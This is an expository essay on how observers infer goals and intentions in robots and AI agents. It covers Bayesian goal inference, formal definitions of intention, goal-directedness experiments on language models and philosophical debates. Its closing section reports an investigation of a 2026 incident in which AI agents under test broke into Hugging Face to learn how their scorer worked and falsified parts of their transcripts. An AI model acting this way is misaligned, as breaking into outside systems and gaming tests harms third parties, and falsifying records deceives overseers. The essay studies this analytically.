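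To work the method by hand, suppose the delivery robot leaves the dock ten times with a low battery. Someone puts the only charger on the left for five of these trips and on the right for the other five, and the robot always turns towards it. The candidate goals are the charger, room A (on the left) and room B (on the right), and they have equal weights.

- The charger goal predicts all ten turns. Averaged over every possible error rate, it gives them probability 1/11.
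- Each room goal is right about five turns out of ten and gives them probability 1/2772. The average over the three goals is about 0.0305.
- A device that responds to the charger's side has one unknown probability of turning left for each side. Averaging over these gives 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, or about 0.0278.

The probability that the robot is an agent is then 0.52, so it is as much a borderline case as the thermostat. But an observer who thinks that a device could not sense the charger has to explain five left and five right turns with a single unknown probability. The turns then have a probability of only 1/2772 if the robot is a device, so the probability that it is an agent rises to 0.99.

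The second comparison is unfair because it gives the agent, but not the device, the charger's location. The balloon experiments have the same imbalance to some degree, since a device responds only to the cell ahead while an agent plans on a map of the whole grid. A high probability of agency may therefore partly reflect how little information the observer allowed the devices.

### What the robot would do if the result were guaranteed

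An intervention can also distinguish two robots that leave the same log, one turning left to charge and the other to block the corridor. If the engineer closes the corridor beyond the charger with a barrier before the robot moves, the robot that intends to charge still turns left, but the other has no reason to. She could instead charge the battery at the dock, so that only the robot that intends to block the corridor turns left.

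Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build a definition of intention from this idea. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some alternative would be just as good for it, provided that the alternative were guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In symbols, let π be the policy the agent follows, π̂ an alternative, and U its utility. The agent intends the outcomes Y if

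E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as π would have made it],

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. The last condition removes side effects. It also allows for several reasons at once, as when Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, and no single benefit would be enough. She also gets a newsletter, but the smallest set of outcomes that explains her gift does not include it.

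The table applies this to the redesigned robot with one charger, which can turn left or stay at the dock. Charging is worth 1. A careless robot gives no weight to a blocked corridor, while a careful one counts it as a loss of 0.2.

| What staying at the dock would also guarantee | Careless robot: stay or turn left | Careful robot: stay or turn left | Does the robot intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot charges | 1 or 1 | 1 or 0.8 | yes |
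| Somebody blocks the corridor | 0 or 1 | −0.2 or 0.8 | no |

Under this definition, both robots intend to charge and neither intends to block the corridor, although charging and blocking occur on exactly the same histories. The definition can distinguish charging from blocking because it also uses a case outside the table of histories, in which the robot charges without leaving the dock. Under Khaitovich and Özgün's definition, the careful robot counted as intending the blockage.

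The values in the table and the causal model behind them are the robot's own. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with the example of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian. The pedestrian is his uncle, but Louis does not know this, so he does not intend the death he causes. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of the outcome in its own model of the world. An agent therefore cannot intentionally cause what it believes it cannot influence. They show that an earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner lacks this property.

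An outsider rarely has access to an agent's model, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of their definition. The observer fixes an outcome in the real environment and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the subjective and behavioural versions agree if the agent is *robustly optimal*, meaning that it follows a best policy under every intervention, and if it departs from the alternative policy only when doing so is strictly better.

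If the agent switches to the alternative once the outcome is fixed, the alternative must then be at least as good as the original policy, which is what the subjective version requires. Conversely, if the alternative is at least as good once the outcome is fixed, the agent switches to it, either because it is better or because the original policy no longer brings a gain.

Real systems are not robustly optimal, and the behavioural version applies to anything that adapts. If any change of action counts as a change of policy, even a thermostat intends to warm the room, since it stops heating when the room is already warm. Ward and colleagues say that ascribing intentions to a system becomes more appropriate the better it can be modelled as a rational agent.

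Researchers applied the behavioural version to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had trained only on levels where the coin was at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course. A complete test would have to check every set of outcomes that includes the coin, which is impractical.

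The tests of the language model GPT-4 are demonstrations, with one dialogue for each condition and no success rates. In one test, a user who may be having a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 tells them to call for help. When the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. In another, GPT-4 is instructed to make the user say "banana". It stops hinting once the user has said the word, but keeps hinting if the user says "apple". By the definition, GPT-4 intended the user to call for help and to say "banana", but did not intend the user to say "apple".

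In the final case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and claimed to know already how to make it. The refusal does not establish that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, because the added sentence also revealed what the text was about. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions before, or the explicit name may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. A clean test has to fix the outcome without changing anything else that the agent responds to, which is hard when the only way to fix the outcome is to mention it.

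### Many goals fit the same behaviour

The standing objection to all these methods is that any record of behaviour fits many goals. If a robot's goal is to end up anywhere at all, nothing it does is a mistake, so this trivial goal fits every record. At the other extreme, an observer can always invent a goal to fit the record, such as making exactly these turns in this order.

More data does not remove the problem. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, imagine a theorist who knows a system's whole *policy*, meaning the probability of each possible response to every sequence of inputs. The theorist then looks for a *teleo-environment*, an imaginary environment that receives the system's actions, returns sensor values and sometimes produces a success signal, which the system need not see. If no other policy is more likely to achieve success at least once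 in this environment, the theorist may describe the system as if it believed it was there and wanted this success. The teleo-environment represents both a goal and a set of beliefs.

Every policy has at least one such interpretation, possibly a trivial one. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) find that a policy is the only best one in some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic. For any deterministic policy, there is an environment in which the first departure from it makes success impossible. A random policy cannot be the only best one, because if it is optimal, the deterministic policies it mixes must be equally good. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* gives the full proofs and an exception for agents with limited memory.

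The delivery robot therefore behaves as if it believed that any move its program does not make would ruin its only chance. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such descriptions will rarely if ever be useful. Such descriptions are still a problem for attempts to recognise agents by their behaviour, including that of Orseau and colleagues, because being optimal for some goal does not distinguish agents from other systems.

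Goals and beliefs are also hard to separate in a single choice. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, an agent enters environment X if its first step succeeds, which has probability 0.9, and environment Y if it fails. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in, and succeeding from there requires action A in X and action B in Y. An agent that only needs to succeed once should choose B, since its choice matters only if the first step failed. An observer who assumed that the agent was choosing the action suited to the environment it thought more likely would wrongly conclude that it believed it was in Y. They call the corresponding rule *value-laden filtering*, in which the beliefs ascribed to the agent at each step are conditional on its not having succeeded yet.

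Bayesian methods handle the trivial goal well. A robot with that goal is equally likely to turn left or right because it has no preference, so any particular sequence of ten turns has a probability of 1/1024. Under the charger goal, the ten turns towards the charger had a probability of 1/11. Because the trivial goal fits every sequence equally well, the observed turns favour any goal that makes them more probable than 1/1024.

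A goal invented to fit the record predicts it perfectly, so only a low starting probability can count against it. Orseau and colleagues suggest weighting a goal by 2^(−length), where the length is the number of bits needed to describe it. "Reach the charger" is then much more probable than a list of turns. If the observer also penalises devices for computing time, they propose doubling the length in the exponent for goals, because agents in their model can plan without a computing-time penalty and everything might otherwise look like an agent. They offer the doubling only as an example. The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in, so an observer whose language has a short word for a strange goal will find that goal plausible.

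Experiments can provide stronger evidence of an agent's goal, but they require assumptions about what the agent believes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that an observer who can design environments can in principle identify an agent's goal, if the agent sees everything, acts optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. The second charger let an observer identify the robot's destination under similar assumptions. A robot with an old map would not meet them, and Arghal and colleagues think language-model agents are unlikely to either. They also cite a 2025 proof by Bellot and colleagues that differences between an agent's model of the world and the actual environment limit what anyone can infer about its goals from its behaviour.

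McGregor and colleagues count the multiplicity of interpretations as a strength of their framework, because they regard describing a system by its goals as an observer's choice. They acknowledge that the framework does not yet rank interpretations. Until it does, the theorist can list the permissible goals but has no reason to prefer "reach room A" to "turn left or fail".

### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

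Researchers who study language models often know a model's goal, because they wrote it into the prompt, so they ask how strongly the model pursues it. Success rates are a poor measure of this, because a weak model may fail even when it uses all its capabilities. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures how far models use their capabilities towards a given goal. By this standard, a robot that drops half its parcels because of a weak gripper may be fully goal-directed, while one that could deliver every parcel but delivers only half is not. Arghal and colleagues report that the measure differs from performance and generalises across tasks.

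In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure of how well a supposed utility function predicts what a system does. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises such behavioural measures. In Arghal and colleagues' summary, it argues that they falter when goals are coarse or underspecified, under uncertainty, and when several agents interact.

Arghal and colleagues combine observations of a model's behaviour with an examination of its internals. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They ran it ten times on each of 300 grids. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% with no obstacles to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the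 model was not just favouring a direction.

They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Removing the door resembles the interventions Ward and colleagues describe, because it guarantees the result the key was for. The drop from 100% to 17% suggests the model fetched the key mostly as a means to reach the goal.

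The remaining 17% suggests that something other than the prompt drew the model towards keys. On grids with two equally short routes, the model took the one with a useless key in 67.3% of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than on matching grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). Arghal and colleagues conjecture that it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who considered only the goal square as a possible goal would have recorded these detours as random errors.

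To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained a small neural network to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activations. The decoded map was right for about 70% of squares and placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been sensible moves given the model's inaccurate representation of the grid.

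That figure needs to be compared with chance, because on an open grid two of the four possible moves often bring the model closer to the goal, so even an unrelated map would make some wrong moves look right. The decoded map also fitted the model's moves less well overall than the real grid did (82.5% against about 87%). Arghal and colleagues suggest that this is because they reduced a blurred picture to one position for the model and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps fitted more moves than the real grid did, but having more candidates also makes it easier for a move to fit one of them.

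They also tried to read plans from the activations. After the model had reasoned about the task, a decoder predicted its next move correctly 66.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The best decoder predicted all of the next five moves correctly in only 7.3% of cases, though the rate for guessing would be about 0.1%.

Reading a map or a plan from activations does not prove that the model acts on it. In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. The model's moves changed only when they edited every layer at once, either at the part of the text that describes the grid or just before the move. Edits to single layers at the positions where they had read the maps had no effect.

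## When observers disagree about an intention

Two people can have the same record of a robot's behaviour, or even the same readings from inside it, and still disagree about what it intends. How to resolve the disagreement depends on what caused it.

| Source of the disagreement | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The bystander sees a left turn and expects the robot in room A, while the dispatcher has "B" on his screen. | Pool the evidence. |
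| Level of description | A visitor says that the robot chose to turn left, while an engineer says that its stored values left it no choice. | Ask which description the question needs. |
| Standards | One person counts a stored destination as an intention, while another thinks that only a conscious being can intend anything. | Argue about the standard. |

### Different information

Suppose the robot is heading to room B with a low battery (h4) and has just turned left. The bystander gives room A a probability of 4/5, and the technician, who can also see the battery light, gives it 1/2. If they pool their evidence, they should both adopt 1/2 rather than the average of 0.65, because the bystander has no evidence that the technician lacks. If the dispatcher then reads out the destination from his screen, the probability of room A falls to 0 for both of them.

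This works because all three use the same table of histories. Two bystanders who watched the same turn may still give room A different probabilities, because only one of them has considered a storeroom on the left. They need to compare their lists of possible goals and then ask the designer whether the robot ever delivers to the storeroom. If they still disagree, they are probably using different descriptions or standards.

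### Different levels of description

In h1, the visitor who says the robot chose to turn left may be thinking only of places, while the engineer has read the robot's memory and denies that the robot chose. As in List's account of levels, they can agree about every history and still give different answers, so they have to decide what they want to know.

McCarthy proposes calling a machine's output a *deliberate action* if the output would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. If we count the stored destination as the robot's intention, the left turn in h1 is deliberate, because changing the destination from A to B and leaving the battery high gives h3, in which the robot turns right. In h2, where the battery is low, the same change gives h4, in which the robot still turns left, so the turn in h2 is not deliberate. A bystander who says in h2 that "it turned left because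 it intends to reach room A" is right about the destination but wrong that it explains the turn.

The test changes one variable and holds the others fixed. McCarthy points out that the world rarely comes divided into separate variables, although an approximate theory of it may. Suppose the dispatcher sends robots to room B only in the evening, when their batteries are low. Someone could then argue that if the destination in h1 had been B, the battery would have been low too, and the robot would have turned left anyway. We should hold the battery level fixed if we are asking whether the program uses the destination, but let it change with the order if we are asking what would have happened had the dispatcher given a different one.

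Observers who share a theory can often settle such disagreements. In McCarthy's example, one ski instructor says a pupil would not have fallen if he had bent his knees, and another says he fell because he failed to put his weight on his downhill ski. After watching a film of the fall, they agree that the first instructor was right. McCarthy thinks they can agree because they accept the same theory of skiing, and that neither has to imagine a complete alternative world. Similarly, two engineers who accept the robot's table can look up the history in which only the destination is different.

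### Different standards for an intention

Some people would accept the table, the memory readings and the test for deliberate action, and still deny that the robot intends anything. They disagree with the others about what the word "intend" requires.

McCarthy sets a low standard for ascribing a belief or an intention to a machine. He considers it legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He ascribes mental qualities one at a time, and refuses to argue with people who say a machine must also do something else before it can have any.

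In his view, an ascription conveys information only if it distinguishes the machine's present state from other states it could have been in. We learn something about the delivery robot from "It intends to reach room A" because the destination could have been B, but we learn nothing from "It intends to obey the laws of physics" because that would hold in any state the robot could be in.

Such ascriptions can be useful even to an engineer who has the whole program and could in principle do without them. McCarthy notes that the engineer may be unable to observe the program's current state, or that a simulation may be far too slow. She may also find a fault sooner by thinking about what the machine believes. If a robot with a low battery keeps driving to an empty wall, she might suppose it believes that the charger is still there, and so check its map before its wheels.

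In his later work, Dennett also argues that the patterns people find by taking the intentional stance are really there in the behaviour, even if they have exceptions. The pattern "it turns towards its stored destination", for example, fails only in h4. On his view, an observer who uses this pattern to predict the robot has found something real, and another observer may find a different real pattern with different exceptions. Thellman and Ziemke (2019) point out in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* that one can accept Dennett's account of how people predict each other without accepting his account of what beliefs and desires are.

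The philosopher John Searle rejects this account. He treats *intentionality*, the property of being about something, as a biological feature of minds. He holds that a computer's symbols are about something only because the people who program and use it interpret them. On this view, the "A" in the robot's memory would refer to room A in the same way a sign on the door does.

A critic could reply that if the staff swapped the names of the two rooms, the stored "A" would still take the robot to the same place, so the link between the symbol and the room does not depend entirely on the users. Searle could answer that a railway track also leads a train to a particular station, but nobody thinks the track is *about* the station. The two sides agree about what the stored value does but disagree about whether that is enough to give it meaning.

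### Baker's argument and Berkich's reply

In 1981, the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued that computers cannot act at all. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, reports her argument as follows:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming an intention requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack such a perspective.
4. Therefore machines are not agents.

Berkich notes that she needs a stronger third premise, that machines *necessarily* lack this perspective, because she wanted to show that no machine could ever act.

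The second premise comes from Hector-Neri Castañeda's analysis, in which someone who intends to do something thinks "I shall do it" and endorses the thought. Baker argued that no name or description can replace "I" here. Oedipus can demand that somebody find the killer of Laius because he does not know that he himself is the killer.

A robot can be in a similar position. Suppose the delivery robot is number 7 in a fleet and receives the message "robot 7 is blocking the corridor". If nothing in its program connects "robot 7" with the wheels it controls, it will stay where it is. A programmer could fix this with one more line of code. Baker would say that this line only adds third-person information, and that no amount of it compels a shift to first-person knowledge. She also denied that any rule-governed process could produce a first-person perspective.

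Berkich attacks the second premise rather than trying to show that a machine could be conscious of itself, which he thinks roboticists would be rash to claim. A caveman who escapes from a sabre-toothed tiger by climbing a tree does so intentionally, but if he first had to think "I shall climb this tree" and endorse the thought, he would probably be too late.

Berkich prefers the philosopher Donald Davidson's account. Someone does one thing with the intention of doing another if they favour the second, believe the first will achieve it, and act because of this attitude and belief. The attitude and belief must also cause the action in the right way. Suppose Smith boards a plane marked "London" to get to London, England. The plane is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker diverts it to England. Smith's wish and belief led him to board, but he got what he wanted only by accident.

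Berkich argues that an agent can have a belief about itself without thinking of itself in the first person. The agent needs a way to represent itself, which the fleet robot gets from its extra line of code, but it does not need self-consciousness.

By Davidson's standard, the delivery robot in h2 does not turn left with the intention of reaching room A, because the low battery produces the turn whatever the destination is. This agrees with McCarthy's test. In h1, the destination helps cause the turn, but the robot's two-line rule contains nothing like a belief that a left turn leads to room A. The redesigned robot, which works out where each turn would take it before choosing one, comes closer to meeting Davidson's standard.

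Berkich also objects to Baker's picture of programming, which he compares to a toy car whose route is set entirely by whoever cut the notches in its plastic disk. Modern machines also get information through sensors and learn by trial and error, and some programs evolve or write other programs. Mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, but the rovers mapped the ground and compared possible routes themselves. Berkich calls this intention-formation of the crudest sort, and accepts that someone still has to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires.

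The examples refute the idea that a machine gets all its information from its programmer, but not Baker's claim about rules, since a learning program also applies rules to its input. Berkich's case therefore depends mainly on his objection to the second premise.

Baker later distinguished a robust first-person perspective, which only persons have, from a rudimentary one. A dog that wants a bone and digs where it buried one reasons from its own point of view without any concept of itself. Baker counted such animals as minimal agents. She also argued that being made for a purpose does not give artifacts a lower status than natural objects. Berkich suggests that Baker's distinction could allow robots at least minimal agency, although Baker did not explain how a child with a rudimentary perspective develops a robust one.

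Observers cannot settle whether to use Baker's original standard or Davidson's from any log of the robot's movements, but they can test a standard against cases on which they agree. The caveman case counts against Castañeda's analysis because the analysis excludes an action that nearly everyone would call intentional. Implying that a falling stone intends to reach the ground would also count against a standard.

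### Agency relative to a reference frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that determining whether a system is an agent requires first making choices of this kind. They start from a four-condition definition of agency, taken largely from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and his colleagues. Applying each condition requires a commitment from the observer, and the four commitments together form a *reference frame*.

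| Condition for agency | What the observer must choose | How the choice affects the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| The system is separate from its surroundings. | A boundary | The system may be the robot alone, or the robot together with the dispatcher. |
| It is the source of its own actions. | The variables in a causal model | If the model begins with the stored values, the turn originates in the robot. If it also includes the dispatcher's order, the turn can be traced back to him. |
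| It has a goal. | A test for when a goal is meaningful | "Reach the stored room" passes if a goal only has to predict most trips, but fails if it has to predict better than the program's own rule. |
| It adapts its behaviour to its goal. | Which changes in behaviour count | The turn changes with the stored values, but the rule that produces the turn never changes. |

Abel and colleagues support each row with earlier work. They illustrate the choice of boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. For the source of action, they cite a method for finding agents in causal models. Kenton and colleagues, who developed the method, say that its result depends on the choice of variables.

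The test for meaningful goals must exclude trivial goals that fit any behaviour, such as a rock's "goal" of rolling downhill. For adaptivity, Abel and colleagues cite their earlier theorem that any policy counts as adaptive or not depending on which changes in behaviour one regards as meaningful.

They offer a philosophical argument, and acknowledge that they have neither defined a reference frame mathematically nor proved their claim. They also call the commitments arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their argument needs. Observers have to choose a frame, but the question they want to answer gives them reasons to prefer one. An investigator who wants to know why a parcel went to the wrong room has good reason to include the dispatcher's order among the variables, because the dispatcher may have made the mistake, while an engineer testing the robot's steering has good reason to leave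 it out.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that if agency is frame-dependent, it is a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system, and so cannot be an objective feature of anything.

One possible reply is that a property can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective. The delivery robot has one speed relative to the floor and another relative to a second robot moving beside it, and anyone who knows which frame is meant can measure the speed. Similarly, once two observers agree on a boundary, a set of variables, a test for goals and a test for adaptation, they can check whether the robot passes both tests.

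But the comparison with speed is imperfect. Physicists have an exact rule for converting a speed from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency. They also leave open which frames are acceptable, although they suggest choosing frames by how well they help people predict or explain behaviour. Without a restriction on frames, even a rock might be an agent in one of them, which would make the objection by Kagan and colleagues hard to answer.

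Kagan and colleagues propose to look for agency in the way that a system processes information. They distinguish three classes of system:

- **Class I** systems convert inputs directly into outputs and have no memory.
- **Class II** systems have memory but follow fixed rules.
- **Class III** systems change their own rules in response to their earlier activity.

They argue that only a Class III system can be an agent, but that not every Class III system is one. They do not want to rely on behaviour alone, because it can be misleading about what a system can do. For example, the best poker player at the table may lose through bad luck. The delivery robot stores two values and applies a fixed rule to them, so it belongs to Class II at most and is not an agent.

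This result seems to need no reference frame, but the classification also depends on how someone describes the system. Suppose a robot learns from its past trips which corridor is quieter. One engineer may say that its rule for choosing a corridor has changed, while another may say that it has always followed the same rule, which chooses a corridor from its whole record of past trips. Kagan and colleagues could answer that an engineer can look inside the robot and see which values change, but she would still have to decide which of them belong to the rule and which to the memory. Their examples include an on/off thermostat in Class I and a "bang-bang" thermostat in Class II, although engineers commonly use "bang-bang" to mean on/off control.

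The delivery robot therefore counts as an agent in some frames and not in others, and observers still have to choose a frame when they use the class system. Two observers who know the robot's program can agree on the answer within each frame, but they still need to argue about whether an agent must be able to change its own rules.

### What people do when they ascribe intentions to robots

Philosophers disagree about when people *should* ascribe intentions to robots. Psychologists and roboticists also study when people actually do so. According to Thellman and Ziemke, this research often confuses four questions:

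- Do robots have minds?
- Do people believe that robots have minds?
- Which mental states do people ascribe to robots?
- Does ascribing mental states to a robot help people to predict what it will do?

Only the last question matters for Dennett's intentional stance, and Thellman and Ziemke found that very few studies had measured it. For example, they criticise a brain-imaging study in which researchers changed what participants believed about their opponent in a game and inferred from this whether the participants took the intentional stance.

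Studies also conflict on which mental states people ascribe to robots. In one, people ascribed memory and planning to robots but not fear, pain or pleasure. Another found that people would not ascribe states that feel good or bad, so they would say that a robot sees red but not that it feels anger. In a third, participants preferred the non-mental wording that a robot had "identified the location" of a box to saying that it "knew" where the box was. The same person may also describe a robot's behaviour in mental terms and then deny that it has a mind when asked directly.

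Thellman and Ziemke recommend measuring predictions with a *false-belief task*, which psychologists developed to study how children understand other people. In a version for the delivery robot, the participant watches someone move the charger from the left side of the hall to the right without updating the robot's map. The robot's battery is low, and the participant predicts which way it will turn. A participant who answers "left" has taken the robot's outdated map into account, while one who answers "right" may have considered only where the charger really is. If nobody had moved the charger, both ways of thinking would have given the same answer.

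The task shows whether people can track what information a robot has. It does not show whether they think the robot has a mind, because "it believes the charger is on the left" and "its map has the charger on the left" lead to the same prediction. Thellman and Ziemke also suspect that predicting robots is sometimes harder than predicting people. On a busy street, one robot may detect objects behind walls while another cannot see through glass. The researchers suggest that people start from what they could see themselves and then adjust for the robot, perhaps not very accurately.

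Thellman and Ziemke think that people can ascribe mental states without taking any position on whether the states are real, as they do when they watch Donald Duck chase the chipmunks who are stealing his popcorn. But this depends on what ascribing a state means. If it means *believing* that the robot has the state, then nobody can ascribe an intention to a robot without thinking that the intention is real. Someone who says "it wants to get to room A" may not be ascribing an intention in this sense at all. The sentence could express any of the following:

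- The speaker believes that the robot literally wants to get there.
- The speaker believes that "A" is stored in the robot's memory and uses "wants" as shorthand.
- The speaker is telling a child a story in which the robot has wishes.
- The speaker has no opinion about the robot's mind but assumes a wish in order to predict where it will go.

In the last case, the speaker accepts the assumption without believing it, as a mathematician may assume a premise to see what follows. Two people can therefore say the same sentence and disagree about the robot. They can also disagree only in their wording, for example when one uses "wants" as shorthand for a stored value and the other insists that the robot "only stores a value". Researchers who use a questionnaire to ask whether a robot wants something cannot distinguish these cases unless they also ask what the participants mean.

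### The motive for the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two main explanations were that the agents wanted to steal the answer keys for their test, or that they wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators from the AI evaluation organisation METR and from Redwood Research concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand the scorer.

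The investigators relied on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. These records also showed that the agents mistakenly thought the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer as well as whether it was correct. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not implemented such a check. Someone who knew this and assumed the agents knew it too would have missed an important reason for their interest in the scorer.

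The outward events alone would not have supported this conclusion. Agents could have broken into the company either to get the answers or to understand the scorer. An outsider who knew only that the break-in happened during a test could have listed both motives, but would have had little basis for choosing between them.

The records also omit a small fraction of the relevant activity. The transcripts were so long and numerous that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. Because an agent produces its own written reasoning, that reasoning is only indirect evidence of its motive.

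The conclusion is about the attack as a whole. About 700 agents took part, and individual agents may have joined for other reasons. A reader who agrees with Baker that machines cannot form intentions can still use the finding by taking "motivated" to refer to whatever information and goals directed the agents' behaviour.

### What an ascription should state

Other people can check a claim about an intention if it comes with five pieces of information. The table gives them for the bystander's claim about the delivery robot after a left turn and for the conclusion about Hugging Face. The last entry for Hugging Face is an illustration, not a condition that METR set.

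| What to state | "The robot intends to reach room A" | "The agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer" |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | A bystander who knows the table of histories but cannot see the battery light | Three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI |
| Evidence | One left turn, which gives room A a probability of 4/5 | Messages, files and transcripts with written reasoning |
| Level of description | The robot's stored values, where "intends" means that the stored destination is A | The group of agents, not each agent's reasons for joining |
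| Rival goals | Delivering to room B after charging | Stealing the answer keys |
| Finding that would withdraw it | The robot enters room B, or "B" is in its memory | For example, missing messages in which most of the agents planned to take the answer keys |

The observer should write down the last item, the condition for withdrawing the claim, before seeing how things turn out. A stop at the charger should make the bystander less confident, but he need not withdraw the claim until the robot enters room B. Without a condition agreed in advance, he could then say that the robot had changed its mind instead of withdrawing the claim.
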